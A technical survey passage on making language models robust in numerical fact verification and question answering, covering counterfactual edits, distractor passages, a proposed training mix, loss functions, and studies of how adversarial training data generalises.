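All of these edits change the claim and leave the evidence alone, whereas VitaminC keeps the claim and changes the evidence. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) had people compare a Wikipedia sentence before and after a revision and write claims that one version supports and the other refutes. One revision changed the sales figure for the Prius family of cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. One claim written for it was that the Prius sold less than 5 million units, and another was that it sold more.

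The writer chose 5 million because Schuster and colleagues had told the claim writers to avoid copying exact values from the evidence. Otherwise, a true claim would share more words with its evidence than a false one, and a model could score well by counting shared words. Many VitaminC claims therefore give an upper or lower bound instead of an exact value.

Training on such data helped early models. A classifier trained on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia, changed its verdict on only 56% of claims when the evidence changed. With VitaminC added to its training data, it did so on 86%.

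Aarnes and Setty took 11,887 test examples from VitaminC in which a real revision had changed a number. Among them were 5,227 pairs with the same claim and opposite correct verdicts. These are the results for the 8B model, with unreadable replies counted as errors:

| Training data | VitaminC accuracy | VitaminC pair accuracy | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96% | 84.25% | – |
| QuanTemp with all six edits | 78.35% | 54.45% | 97.52% |
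| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% | 80.86% |
| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% | 98.20% |

The model that did well on edited claims got just over half of the pairs right, 30 percentage points below the untuned model. It wrongly confirmed a claim in 31.5% of pairs and wrongly rejected one in 15.0%, while the untuned model made each kind of error in 8% to 9% of pairs.

In a typical error, the model accepts $24.9 million as "more than $25 million". The two amounts differ by only 0.4%, and the model seems to rely on how close they are and ignore the comparison in the claim.

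The QuanTemp edits could easily have taught it this. Claims that stay true contain the same number in other words, a rounded value or a range around it. Claims made false mostly contain a number further away. A model can therefore learn to accept numbers that are close enough and reject the rest, and nearly every training example will reward it. On claims with a bound, the same rule fails in both directions. Take the claim "The Aldery Bridge is more than 1,150 metres long", and a model that accepts any number within 10% of the one in the evidence:

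| Length in the evidence | Distance between the numbers | Verdict by closeness | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,149 metres | 0.1% | True | False |
| 1,194 metres | 3.7% | True | True |
| 1,900 metres | 39.5% | False | True |

Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the fine-tuned model answered at once, while the untuned model wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before each verdict. When Aarnes and Setty told the fine-tuned model to extract and compare the numbers step by step, it still gave only a verdict, and its pair accuracy fell to 46%. A prompt explaining that a number close to a bound does not necessarily satisfy it raised pair accuracy to 69%, about halfway back to the untuned model's score.

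Lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on VitaminC also answers without reasoning first and gets 96.56% of pairs right. The length of the evidence can't be the whole explanation either. VitaminC's evidence has a median of 26 words and QuanTemp's has 535, but the untuned model was given the same short VitaminC passages.

### Judging closeness and comparing quantities

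Even before fine-tuning, models are worst at comparing quantities when the two are close. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For quantities $r_1u_1$ and $r_2u_2$, where $s(u)$ is the size of unit $u$ in a common base unit, they measured the difference as

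$$\log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s(u_1) - \log s(u_2).$$

A positive result means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the result is about −0.04 (using base-10 logarithms). Accuracy was high when the difference was large and fell sharply near zero.

They then tested which features of a question best predicted the model's preference. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in the base Qwen3-4B model's preferences. Two simple cues, whether the first number is larger and whether the first unit is larger, explained 76%. These cues usually give the right answer when the quantities are far apart, but they often conflict when the quantities are close, as when a claim of "more than 1.15 kilometres" is checked against 1,149 metres.

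A model that compares two numbers incorrectly may still have the information it needs to compare them correctly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580 is larger. Qwen3-8B answered 70% correctly, but a simple classifier that read the model's hidden states could pick the larger number 98.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on such questions raised the model's accuracy to 96.2%. Adding a training term that rewarded hidden states that made the larger number easy to identify raised it to 99.0%.

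These were bare comparisons in a fixed format. But if the same holds for claims and evidence, training mainly has to teach the model to use a comparison it can already make. Examples that reward only closeness do not teach it to do this.

Getting bounds right matters in practice. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined errors in answers about heart treatment. Experts confirmed 59 errors, of which 25 were wrong numerical thresholds, more than any other type.

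Models can also be too strict about numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often rejected claims that had merely rounded a number, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow minor rounding. *TabVer* (2024) explains that an unqualified number can mean "exactly" or "at least", depending on the sentence. If everybody who scored two goals received a bonus, a player who scored five presumably received one too. A rule based only on closeness would get this wrong, as would one that requires an exact match.

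### Training on both kinds of change

Training on 16,000 VitaminC examples, without the QuanTemp edits, raised pair accuracy from 84.25% for the untuned model to 96.56%. It also cut wrong confirmations to 2.5% of pairs, compared with 31.5% for the model trained on edited claims.

Most of the seven-point gain in single-verdict accuracy over the untuned model came from always giving a readable answer. The untuned model scored 90.96% with its 704 unreadable replies counted as errors, and 96.68% on the replies that contained a verdict. Excluding unreadable replies also widens its lead over the model trained on QuanTemp, which always gave a verdict but was right only 78.35% of the time.

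The VitaminC model also had a weakness. It scored 80.86% on QuanTemp, below the untuned model, and got only 58% of masked claims right. Training on both datasets together fixed both models' weaknesses without trading one skill for the other. The combined model scored slightly higher on each dataset than the model trained on that dataset alone, by 0.68 points on QuanTemp and 0.59 points in pair accuracy on VitaminC. It trained on about twice as many examples as either of the others, which may explain these small gains.

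So the training method worked for changed evidence as well as changed claims, but a model trained on one did not gain the skill needed for the other. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already given reason to doubt that edited examples teach general skills. The models in that study judged whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples to their training data helped no more on other datasets than adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and could make the models less robust on difficult test examples.

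### Spanish claims and a second English dataset

The skill carried over to Spanish. Aarnes and Setty tested the 8B model, trained only on the English QuanTemp data, on 2,633 Spanish claims and 13,827 edited versions of them. Overall accuracy rose only from 96.4% to 97.4%, but about 96% of the correct verdicts were "false", which the untuned model already handled well. On true claims edited to be false, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 97.1%. On claims that stayed true, accuracy barely changed, from 79.0% to 79.6%, so the trained model still rejected about one in five.

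The untuned model's 73.7% accuracy covers only the 175 of those 717 claims on which it gave a readable verdict. If the unreadable replies count as errors, its accuracy drops to 18%. The gain from training on these true claims made false is therefore 23 points if unreadable replies are excluded and 79 if they count as errors. Comparing the models only on the 9,090 test examples of all kinds where both gave a verdict avoids this problem. On those examples, training raised accuracy by 2.3 points, far more than chance would explain.

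On AVeriTeC, another English fact-checking dataset, training did not make the model's verdicts more accurate. The test had 119 claims and 631 edited versions, with evidence passages that Claude Opus 4.7 drafted from questions and answers in the dataset. Among the 469 examples on which both models gave a verdict, the untuned model was right 95.3% of the time and the trained model 94.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.51$).

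The trained model gave a readable verdict on all 750 examples, while the untuned model gave none on 281. If these failures count as errors, the trained model scores 93.2% and the untuned model 59.6%. But much of this gap may come from formatting. In a test on QuanTemp with a different prompt, the scoring program rejected 3,599 of the untuned model's replies, and 96.8% of these contained a valid verdict inside a longer answer.

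## Combining the three and checking for side effects

No published study seems to have trained a model on paraphrases, distractor passages and changed numbers together and then removed each kind in turn. The best way to combine them is therefore partly guesswork.

Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, came closest. They took the search results for each question and replaced some passages with irrelevant ones, with passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, or with passages rewritten to support a wrong answer. They then trained two small models on two tasks: labelling each passage as useful or defective, and answering the question. They tested each task alone, but they didn't remove the kinds of passage one at a time, and they reworded no questions. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three datasets:

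| Training | Original search results | All passages replaced, mixed kinds | All passages support a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| Answering from partly replaced results | 42.7 | 29.5 | 30.3 |
| Labelling passages, and answering from original results | 49.7 | 25.7 | 22.7 |
| Labelling and answering, both with replaced passages | 48.4 | 31.9 | 33.8 |

The model trained only to answer from partly replaced results did slightly worse on the original results than the untuned model. The model trained both to answer from the original results and to label passages did best on them. Altered examples therefore probably need to be mixed with ordinary ones, although the labelling task may also have helped.

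### Opposite labels for the same edit

When a passage supported a wrong answer, Tu and colleagues trained the model to give the original answer anyway. Li and colleagues did the reverse in knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), their 2022 method. If they changed the answer in a passage, the target changed with it. If the passage was irrelevant, the target was whatever the model had answered from memory before fine-tuning, even if that was wrong. With $M$ as the original model, $M'$ as the fine-tuned one, $q$ as the question, $c$ as the passage and $a$ as the answer that the passage supports,

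$$M'(q,c)=\begin{cases} a & \text{if } c \text{ answers } q,\\ M(q) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They avoided using the correct answer as the target for irrelevant passages because that target made models more likely to ignore relevant ones. They also point out that earlier training on altered passages alone taught models to follow a passage but not to disregard an irrelevant one.

Every example in the set below uses the instruction "Answer only from the passages", so the correct answer matches the edited text, and the model abstains when no passage answers the question.

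### A training set from 1,000 seed examples

Suppose there are 1,000 training seeds, at least 500 of which have a numerical answer.

| Item | Count | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1,000 | Original question and passage | 1,149 metres |
| Paraphrase | 500 | "What does the Aldery Bridge measure from end to end?" | 1,149 metres |
| Gold passage and hard distractor | 400 | Aldery 1,149, Westmark 1,194 | 1,149 metres |
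| Hard distractor alone | 100 | Westmark 1,194 | "The passages do not give its length" |
| Number changed in gold passage | 300 | Aldery 1,187, Westmark 1,194 | 1,187 metres |
| Number changed in distractor | 300 | Aldery 1,149, Westmark 1,232 | 1,149 metres |
| Bound question, original passage | 200 | "Is the Aldery Bridge more than 1,170 metres long?" (Aldery 1,149) | No |
| Bound question, changed number | 200 | The same question (Aldery 1,187) | Yes |

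The combined set has 3,000 items, of which 1,000 involve number changes in 500 matched pairs. In 300 of the pairs, the same change of 38 metres is made to the gold passage in one item and to the distractor in the other. Without the distractor version, a model could learn to output any number that contradicts its memory. The gold passage should contain the larger number in half of these pairs and come first in half of them, or the model could learn to pick a number by size or position.

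The other 200 pairs ask about a bound that lies between the two lengths. Both lengths are close to the bound, so a model can't answer by judging closeness, the way Aarnes and Setty's model did. In half of these pairs the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", and in the other half from "yes" to "no".

Each of the 100 distractor-only items shares its seed with one of the 400 that pair a distractor with the gold passage, so the model trains on cases where adding a passage changes the answer.

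All of these proportions are judgement. The evidence supports including certain kinds of item, but not these amounts:

- **Matched pairs.** Aarnes and Setty describe a general "distrust the number" reflex in the model they trained only on random replacements, so edits that change the answer need partners that don't. An equal split within each pair is a natural choice, but nobody has compared it with others.
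- **Unaltered items.** They make up a third of the set. Aarnes and Setty used half, while one of the mixtures in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) contains 22% standard questions and 78% whose passages conflict with the model's memory. Aarnes and Setty's model lost no overall accuracy when they left the unaltered examples out, so the best share could be lower.
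- **Paraphrases and distractors.** Separate experiments support each kind, but the equal split of 500 and 500 is arbitrary. Yu and colleagues trained on paraphrases without passages, so their gains may not carry over fully to questions with passages.
- **Abstentions.** The 100 abstentions are a cautious guess, because too many could teach the model to decline questions it can answer.
- **Size of the change.** About half of the changes could be under 10%, where Aarnes and Setty's trained model still made the most errors. They didn't test whether more small changes in training would help.

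A language model can write the edited passages. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts the model to replace every mention of the old answer, adjust the grammar and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer is a number, the edited passage also needs to be checked for mentions of the old value in other units.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to catch wrong labels. One model writes an altered answer that should receive the opposite label, and a different model checks the pair in both orders. If the checks fail or disagree, the first model tries again, and the pair is dropped after a fixed number of failures. The checking model is also separate from the one being trained, which makes it less likely to share that model's mistakes.

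### The combined loss

Let $L_C$, $L_P$, $L_D$ and $L_N$ be the average losses on the unaltered, paraphrase, distractor and number items. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=w_CL_C+w_PL_P+w_DL_D+w_NL_N, \qquad L_g=-\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in g}\log p(y\mid x).$$

With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, this is the same as ordinary training on the shuffled items.

A model that always gave each seed's original answer would get 2,400 of the 3,000 items right, or 80%. It would miss only the 300 items with changed gold passages, the 200 with changed bound questions and the 100 that call for abstention. High training accuracy can therefore hide a failure to react to changes that alter the answer. Equal weights are simpler to start with, but if validation shows this fault, doubling the weight of those 600 items would give them the same total weight as the 1,200 altered items whose answer stays the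 same.

The loss for each answer should also be an average over its tokens. Otherwise a twelve-token abstention has about three times the influence of a four-token answer that gives a length.

### What each training method penalises

| Method | What it penalises | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | A low probability for the correct answer, one item at a time | Whether the two members of a pair are treated consistently |
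| Contrastive pairs | Different predictions when the answer stays the same, or similar ones when it changes | A pair of consistent but wrong answers, or a change to another wrong answer |
| Preference training | Too little preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one | Other wrong answers, and a fall in the right answer's probability |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts that score below the average for the same input | Questions on which every attempt gets the same score |

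A contrastive penalty compares the model's predictions on the two members of a pair. If $D$ is the difference between them and $m$ is the smallest difference wanted when the answer changes, one common form is

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\begin{cases}D & \text{if the answer stays the same,}\\ \max(0,m-D) & \text{if it changes.}\end{cases}$$

This penalty must be combined with an ordinary answer loss, because neither line measures whether the answers are right. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) applies a related penalty when a significant change to a model's written reasoning doesn't change its answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a model that scores answers to show both behaviours. It uses small edits that make an answer better or worse, then pairs the same answers with an unrelated question, where the difference shouldn't matter.

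Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference training. *Stable-RAG* (2026) uses it to reduce errors caused by the order of retrieved passages. Each item has a preferred and a rejected answer. For each answer, let $r$ be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss on the item is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_{\text{preferred}}-\log r_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

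where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength. For the passage that gives 1,187 metres, the rejected answer could be the old 1,149. For the original passage with a distractor, it could be Westmark's 1,194.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when the right answer becomes less likely. It is 0.693 when the model matches the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.659 if training halves the probability of the right answer and cuts that of the wrong one to a quarter.

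In GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning covered earlier, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the same input, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight attempts are right and each earns 1 point, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the rewards, so near-misses that it always gets wrong need supervised examples first. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* applies GRPO to two different passages for each question, but compares attempts only within one passage. One could reward consistency across a pair directly by giving an extra point when both members are right.

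Supervised training is the simplest starting point for this set because every item has a known target. But it can damage other skills, as it did for both Qwen models in Lee, Jo and colleagues' experiments with distractors.

### When models learn to ignore real changes

Welbl and colleagues found in 2020 that models often kept their answer when a question's meaning changed, and they tried to correct this through training. They swapped names in questions for others of the same type and trained BERT to reply that the passage had no answer. Before training, their search found a swap that kept the answer and raised its probability for 54.7% of the questions that BERT answered. Training on random swaps cut this to 18.9%, but training on swaps chosen because they fooled the model cut it only to 28.3%, so harder examples were not better here. The gains also held for names never used in training,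 where the rate fell from 51.7% to 20.7% with random swaps and to 23.8% with chosen ones. These were still name swaps, so the result doesn't show that the models would detect a different type of edit.

Training on random swaps lowered F1 on answerable questions from 77.1 to 72.2. This drop isn't visible in the overall F1 of 76.5 because F1 rose on unanswerable questions.

In another test, they trained a model on passages with only one number each and tested it on passages with several. Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9. A control model trained without this mismatch scored 80.5, so the altered questions closed about a third of the gap.

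More recent models can have the same fault without any robustness training. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six leading models of that year 50 programming problems and changed words such as "max" to "min". A correct program for the changed problem should fail the original tests, but only 54% of the models' programs did. Even this overstates how often the models adapted correctly, because programs with unrelated bugs also fail, and the models failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. Replacing the descriptive function name with a neutral one raised the 54% to about 66%. A famous bridge's name might similarly lead a model to repeat a length it remembers.

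In Dong and Qin's graph experiment, training a network to ignore irrelevant additions made it miss relevant ones too. Ordinary supervised training alone caused most of this damage, without any penalty for inconsistent predictions. But the task didn't require the trade-off. When they ran the network without robustness training on separate parts of each graph, it ignored every irrelevant addition and still responded to 98.1% of the relevant ones.

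They never trained on answer-changing additions, so the experiment doesn't show whether matched pairs would have prevented the loss.

### Costs outside the task

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) looked for damage beyond the training task. The study fine-tuned TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on healthcare, legal or financial data, with and without alterations. It also tested three methods meant to preserve safety and ran everything three times, for a total of 216 runs.

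Each example in the altered data had a 60% chance of being changed. Every changed example began with a misleading statement from the same field. Depending on the dataset, it also had either an altered answer or an added sentence that contradicted the correct conclusion.

For two multiple-choice datasets, the program altered the answer by shuffling the options and updating the label to match, so the answer stayed correct. But for a set of financial sentences labelled by sentiment, it changed the label without changing the sentence's meaning. As a result, about 60% of the examples from that source taught the model a wrong answer.

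The table shows the change in score relative to the untuned model. TruthfulQA measures how strongly a model favours true answers over common falsehoods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, in the share of 200 harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model and field | TruthfulQA, ordinary data | TruthfulQA, altered data | Harmful requests, ordinary data | Harmful requests, altered data |
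|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | −0.069 | −0.068 | +10.3 | +5.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B, legal | −0.008 | −0.016 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | −0.056 | −0.066 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | −0.026 | −0.018 | +4.8 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, legal | +0.022 | +0.020 | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | +0.021 | +0.018 | +2.7 | +6.8 |

Fine-tuning often had unwanted side effects, but altering the data didn't consistently make them worse. TinyLlama refused no harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so the refusal test is of little use for measuring side effects in that model. The wrong sentiment labels may still have done undetected damage, because neither benchmark tests sentiment. The study also doesn't show whether the alterations made the models more robust, because it tested each model's task performance only on data like its own training data.

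Mixing in responses from a general preference dataset to protect safety instead raised Gemma's non-refusals after healthcare training by another 45 points, probably because most of those responses were helpful answers and few were refusals. The scoring program missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which made Llama's non-refusal rate after legal training look like 70% when it was 10%. A program that counts abstentions could miss some for the same reason.

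Damage to general skills can be much worse. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), fine-tuning the last four layers of a trained model on misspelled text seemed to make it more resistant to noise, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to nearly zero.

### Warning signs

The remedies below follow from the likely causes, but nobody has tested them together on a mixture like this one.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
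|---|---|---|
| The model rejects correct ranges and rounded numbers | Every edited number in training made a claim false | Add edits of the same kind that keep the claim true |
| It repeats the old answer after a number changes | Too many items keep their original answer | Add matched pairs, or give answer-changing items more weight |
| It accepts $24.9 million as "more than $25 million" | It learned to judge closeness | Add bound questions with numbers just above and below the bound |
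| It abstains when a passage contains the answer | Too many items lack a gold passage | Use fewer, and pair each with a version that includes the gold passage |
| Accuracy on unaltered questions falls | Paraphrases changed the meaning, labels are wrong, or there are too few unaltered items | Check a sample by hand, remove bad items and add unaltered ones |
| It does well on edited numbers but misses an added passage that contains the answer | Added passages never changed the answer in training | Add passages that do change it, and test for this separately |
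| General skills decline | The training was too strong or too narrow | Lower the learning rate, stop earlier and mix in general tasks |
| It refuses fewer harmful requests | Fine-tuning weakened earlier safety training | Add examples of appropriate refusals and test again |
| The DPO loss stays near 0.693 | The model isn't learning to separate the two answers | Check the pairs, the learning rate and the reference model |

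## Whether the gains reach unseen questions

A model that does well on new altered examples may have learned to read more carefully, or may only have learned how those examples are made. Jia and Liang found the first clear sign of this problem when they retrained a reading model on AddSent's false sentences. The model then did well on AddSent, but its F1 score fell by more than 30% when they put the false sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers.

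### A false sentence that always comes last

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, worked out what such a model learns. AddSent always adds its sentence at the end of the paragraph, and it has one fixed false answer for each type of answer, such as "Chicago" for any place. A model can therefore pass with two rules:

- Never answer from the last sentence.
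- Never give an answer from AddSent's short list of false ones.

Neither rule requires the model to compare the sentence with the question. A model trained with the Westmark sentence always last could learn to skip the last sentence, and it might then answer "1,194 metres" if the Westmark sentence came first.

Their alternative, AddSentDiverse, inserts the false sentence at a random position and takes the false answer from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. They trained an improved version of BiDAF on ordinary SQuAD data, and then on mixtures in which a fifth of the examples were adversarial. The test questions came from SQuAD's development set, which they had not used for training. These are the F1 scores:

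| Training data | No false sentence | Last (AddSent) | First | Random position | First, new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Training on the varied data gave an average F1 score 24.2 points higher on the last three tests than training on AddSent's own data. It gave a slightly lower score on AddSent itself, so testing only on AddSent would have favored the model that did worse on those three tests.

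The position of the false sentence mattered far more than the list of false answers. A model trained with the false sentence always first scored 79.81 when that sentence came first in the test and 60.22 when it came last. A model trained with random positions but a fixed list of false answers lost less than four points when the test used different ones.

All these tests use false sentences built by the same rules, for example by replacing a word with its opposite. The gains extended to new questions and positions, but Wang and Bansal did not test a different kind of distractor.

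### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

People can write more varied questions than a set of rules can. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised study of whether people write better training questions when they try to fool a model. The 741 participants read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that the text answered. The study randomly assigned them to work without a model or to try to fool either BERT or ELECTRA. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each success. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

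For the passages on which somebody had fooled BERT, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions:

- The "fooling" set has only questions that BERT got wrong.
- The "attempted" set has a random sample of questions by people who were trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded.
- The "ordinary" set has questions by people who worked without a model.

Each set has the same number of questions per passage, so they differ only in how people wrote the questions and which ones were kept. The table gives average exact match, calculated from the published scores, on three earlier adversarial test sets and on 12 other question-answering datasets.

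| Model and test | Fooling | Attempted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adversarial sets | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT, 12 other datasets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa, 12 other datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA, adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA, 12 other datasets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa a great deal on adversarial tests, but training on ordinary questions worked better on other tests. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions. Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled a model. On the 12 datasets, models trained on all the questions written to fool a model scored one to three points below those trained on ordinary questions, and models trained only on the questions that succeeded scored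 another five to seven points lower.

One reason may be bad labels. Selecting questions that the model seems to get wrong raises the share with bad labels, as it does with paraphrases, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. The questions that fooled BERT were also less varied. Among the 1,130 questions held out from each set, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", but only 50 of those that fooled BERT did, probably because BERT was good at dates and writers learned to avoid them.

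Mixing in other data reduced the harm but did not always remove it. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the attempted questions raised the average to 47.0 and adding the ordinary ones raised it to 47.7, but adding the fooling ones lowered it to 42.2.

DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic, was an exception. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on it after training on ordinary questions and 38.1 after training on questions written to try to fool BERT. DROP's writers had also tried to fool a model, and BERT's weakness with numbers may have led people to write similar questions. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those meant to fool BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. The gain on DROP may therefore come from more practice with numbers, which ordinary questions about numbers could also have provided.

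### Adversarial questions written by a model

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) gives a more encouraging result. The study trained a language model to write questions, using 10,000 from SQuAD and 30,000 from AdversarialQA, a set that people wrote to fool three models. The new questions then went through a filter of six question-answering models:

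1. If at least five gave the intended answer, the question stayed.
2. Otherwise, if at least two agreed on an answer, that answer became the label.
3. If no two agreed, the question was dropped.

This, together with a check that each intended answer was plausible, left 380,785 questions. RoBERTa trained first on these and then on the human-written questions in SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Its F1 on the hardest part of AdversarialQA was 58.0, up from 53.1 when it trained on the human-written questions alone. Scores also rose on nine of the 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used, with an average gain of about 1.8 points over all 12.

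In the same study, people tried to fool the finished models with new questions about SQuAD passages. They succeeded 17.6% of the time against the model trained only on human-written questions, and 8.8% of the time against the one also trained on synthetic questions. This is a harder test than a fixed set of questions because people can adapt to a model's weaknesses. Each person was randomly assigned a model, and an expert checked every success.

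Adding more synthetic data had mixed results. A version trained on 1.5 million more questions gained 8.8 F1 points on SearchQA, the largest gain on any dataset, but lost 5.3 on TriviaQA. People fooled this version 12.3% of the time.

The filter may explain much of the difference from Kaushik and colleagues' results. They kept questions that a model got wrong, while this filter kept questions on which several models agreed, which removes many bad labels. The amount of data also differs by a factor of more than 30. Showing that the adversarial style matters would require comparing the final model with one trained on equally many synthetic questions in the ordinary style. A smaller test comes close to this comparison, with about 87,600 synthetic questions in each set. Adding AdversarialQA to the question writer's training raised F1 from 32.3 to 44.1 on one part of AdversarialQA and from 82.6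 to 84.7 on SQuAD, but the test did not cover the other datasets.

### Why edited examples can narrow what a model learns

Joshi and He (2021) show in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that editing one feature of an example to change its answer can teach a model to ignore the other features.

Take claims about bridges, and suppose that two features help to tell true claims from false ones: whether the number matches the evidence ($x_1$) and whether the bridge's name does ($x_2$). Let $y$ be 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. In ordinary data, both features are related to the label, so the average of $y\,x_2$ is some positive number $\mu_2$. Now add a copy of each claim in which only the number has changed so as to reverse the label. The name feature is the same as before but the label has the opposite sign, so the average of $y\,x_2$ over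 originals and copies is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu_2) = 0.$$

The name no longer predicts the label, and in Joshi and He's simplified linear model it gets no weight. Such a model would accept "The Westmark Bridge is 1,149 metres long" based on the Aldery passage. The edits remove misleading cues in the same way, which is why people make them. But Joshi and He prove that edited data can do more harm than good if the edits cover too few of the useful features.

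They then tested RoBERTa on types of edits absent from its training data. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about passages. The table shows accuracy on test edits to number words, such as changing "two children" to "three children".

| Edits in the training data | Sentence pairs | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 61.0% |
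| Single words replaced | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Words inserted | 66.3% | – |
| Negation changed | – | 61.8% |

Every kind of edited data did worse than the same amount of ordinary data on sentence pairs, but two of the three kinds improved results on BoolQ by at least nine points. This difference may partly reflect the number of edits, since fewer edits do less to cancel out other features. Edited examples made up half of the sentence-pair data but only 683 of BoolQ's 9,427 examples.

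Variety in the edits helped more than quantity. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edits while keeping the number of sentence pairs at 1,400, accuracy on a second dataset rose. But with more than about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better than edited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* also links the gains from edited examples to a greater variety of word sequences.

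Edits can also create new shortcuts. People often reversed a label by adding "not", which strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. On test pairs where a negated sentence was not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Stronger models may gain less from training on edited data. On the second dataset, this training raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are far weaker than current ones.

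### Real revisions of Wikipedia passages

Artificial edits may not resemble the changes a deployed system encounters. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, replaced passages in six question-answering datasets with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history. They kept a question only if its reference answers still appeared in the new text, so most of these edits preserve the answer.

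On the full SQuAD sets, the revisions lowered the overall F1 of BERT and 15 related models by less than 2%. Wu and colleagues then collected the questions on which these models failed after a revision and gave them to larger language models. The headline drop of 28.28% comes from these selected questions and is a relative drop for one model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, whose score fell from 32.8% to 23.5%. No other large model lost more than 17% of its score on either of the two selected sets. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. On four further datasets, where Wu and colleagues had not selected for failures, the largest drop was 10% and a few scores rose.

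Wu and colleagues retrained six of the smaller models with revised passages added to the training data. The table gives F1 on the selected questions before and after retraining.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1, original | SQuAD 1.1, revised | SQuAD 2.0, original | SQuAD 2.0, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 | 59.1 → 55.4 | 43.3 → 45.5 |
| BERT-large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 | 68.4 → 69.3 | 55.0 → 59.5 |
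| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 → 86.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 80.7 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 67.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 84.3 → 82.7 | 68.5 → 71.8 |
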